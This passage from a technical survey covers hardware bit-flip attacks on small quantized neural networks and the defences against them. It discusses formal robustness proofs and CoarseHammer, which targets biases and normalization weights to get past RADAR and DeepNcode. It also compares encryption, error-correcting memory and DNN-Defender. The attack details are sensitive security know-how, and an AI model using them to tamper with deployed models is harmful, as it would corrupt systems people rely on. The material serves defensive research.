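The range may include values that no flip can produce, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. BFAVerifier then turns the question into an exact optimization problem, which it can solve given enough time. It was up to 30 times as fast as checking every altered network separately, and it proved most of the benchmark networks safe within the chosen limits.

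The networks were small, with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, and they classified handwritten digits or gave advice for avoiding aircraft collisions. By default, the attacker could change only one parameter, and each proof covered only a limited set of inputs. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits from the 93 million in an 8-bit ResNet-18, so similar guarantees for large classifiers would require much better methods. For a small safety-critical network, however, a proof is stronger evidence of robustness than any number of failed attacks.

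BFAVerifier covers biases as well as weights, but it assumes that both have the same number of bits, so its results don't apply to networks that store biases in 32 bits.

### Unprotected biases, normalization weights and code

Guan and colleagues protect only the weights, not the 32-bit biases. RADAR's checksums and DeepNcode's codewords also cover only quantized weights. CoarseHammer would bypass all three defenses because it targets biases and normalization weights. Abumandour and colleagues found that limiting activations to their normal range did not change CoarseHammer's success rate, because 8-bit networks already clip activations to nearly the same range.

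One remedy is to keep three copies of these small tensors and take a majority vote on each bit. The 128 biases in the earlier layer of 73,728 weights occupy 512 bytes, so two more copies would add 1.4% to the layer's size. In the worst case among Abumandour and colleagues' convolutional networks, high-precision tensors hold nearly a tenth of the parameter bits, so two more copies would add almost a fifth to the network's parameter storage.

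Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that existing defences don't protect networks compiled into standalone programs, whose code gives attackers new targets.

### Encryption and error-correcting memory

Defences that do not use the weight distribution can cover every tensor. The table compares how they affect an attacker who reads bits and one who changes them.

| Defence | Against reading | Against changing |
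|---|---|---|
| In-place error correction | None | Corrects one flip per 64-bit block of weights |
| RADAR | None | Detects most sign flips in weights |
| DeepNcode | None | Requires several flips per weight |
| Binary or clustered weights | None; a known sign reveals more | Can make each flip less harmful |
| Full error-correcting memory | None | Corrects one flip per block in any tensor |
| Encryption alone | Hides stored bits | Doesn't prevent damage |
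| Encryption with authentication | Hides stored bits | Detects changes in any tensor |

Redundancy can help an attacker who reads the memory. With the error-correcting codes described here, an attacker who knows all but three bits of a block can calculate the missing ones exactly. Clustering also makes partial leaks more informative. In a Gaussian layer, estimating the weights from their signs alone still leaves 36% of the squared error. But if all positive weights have nearly the same value, and all negative weights do too, an attacker who knows the signs knows almost everything except the scale. The closer-to-zero method of Ghavami and colleagues would work poorly on such a layer, but an attacker who knew about the clustering could guess the two centres instead.

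Encryption prevents these guesses because encrypted bits look random whatever the distribution of the weights, but an attacker can still cause damage by flipping them. Memory encryption often works on blocks of 16 bytes, and in common schemes one flipped bit turns the whole block into random data. In the Gaussian layer with a standard deviation of 21 codes, this causes nearly six times the squared error of one sign flip. An attacker who wants to change how the network classifies particular images loses control over the result, but one who only wants to disable the network may not need it.

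An authentication code, a short checksum that depends on a secret key, lets the chip detect changes to the data before using it, but it takes extra memory and time. The chip still has to decrypt the weights before multiplying them, so encrypted memory doesn't protect against the power measurements described earlier.

*DNN-Defender* disrupts Rowhammer by moving rows of data inside the memory chip, so that a targeted attack does no more damage than a random one. Even random flips can be disastrous in high-precision tensors, so those tensors need additional protection.
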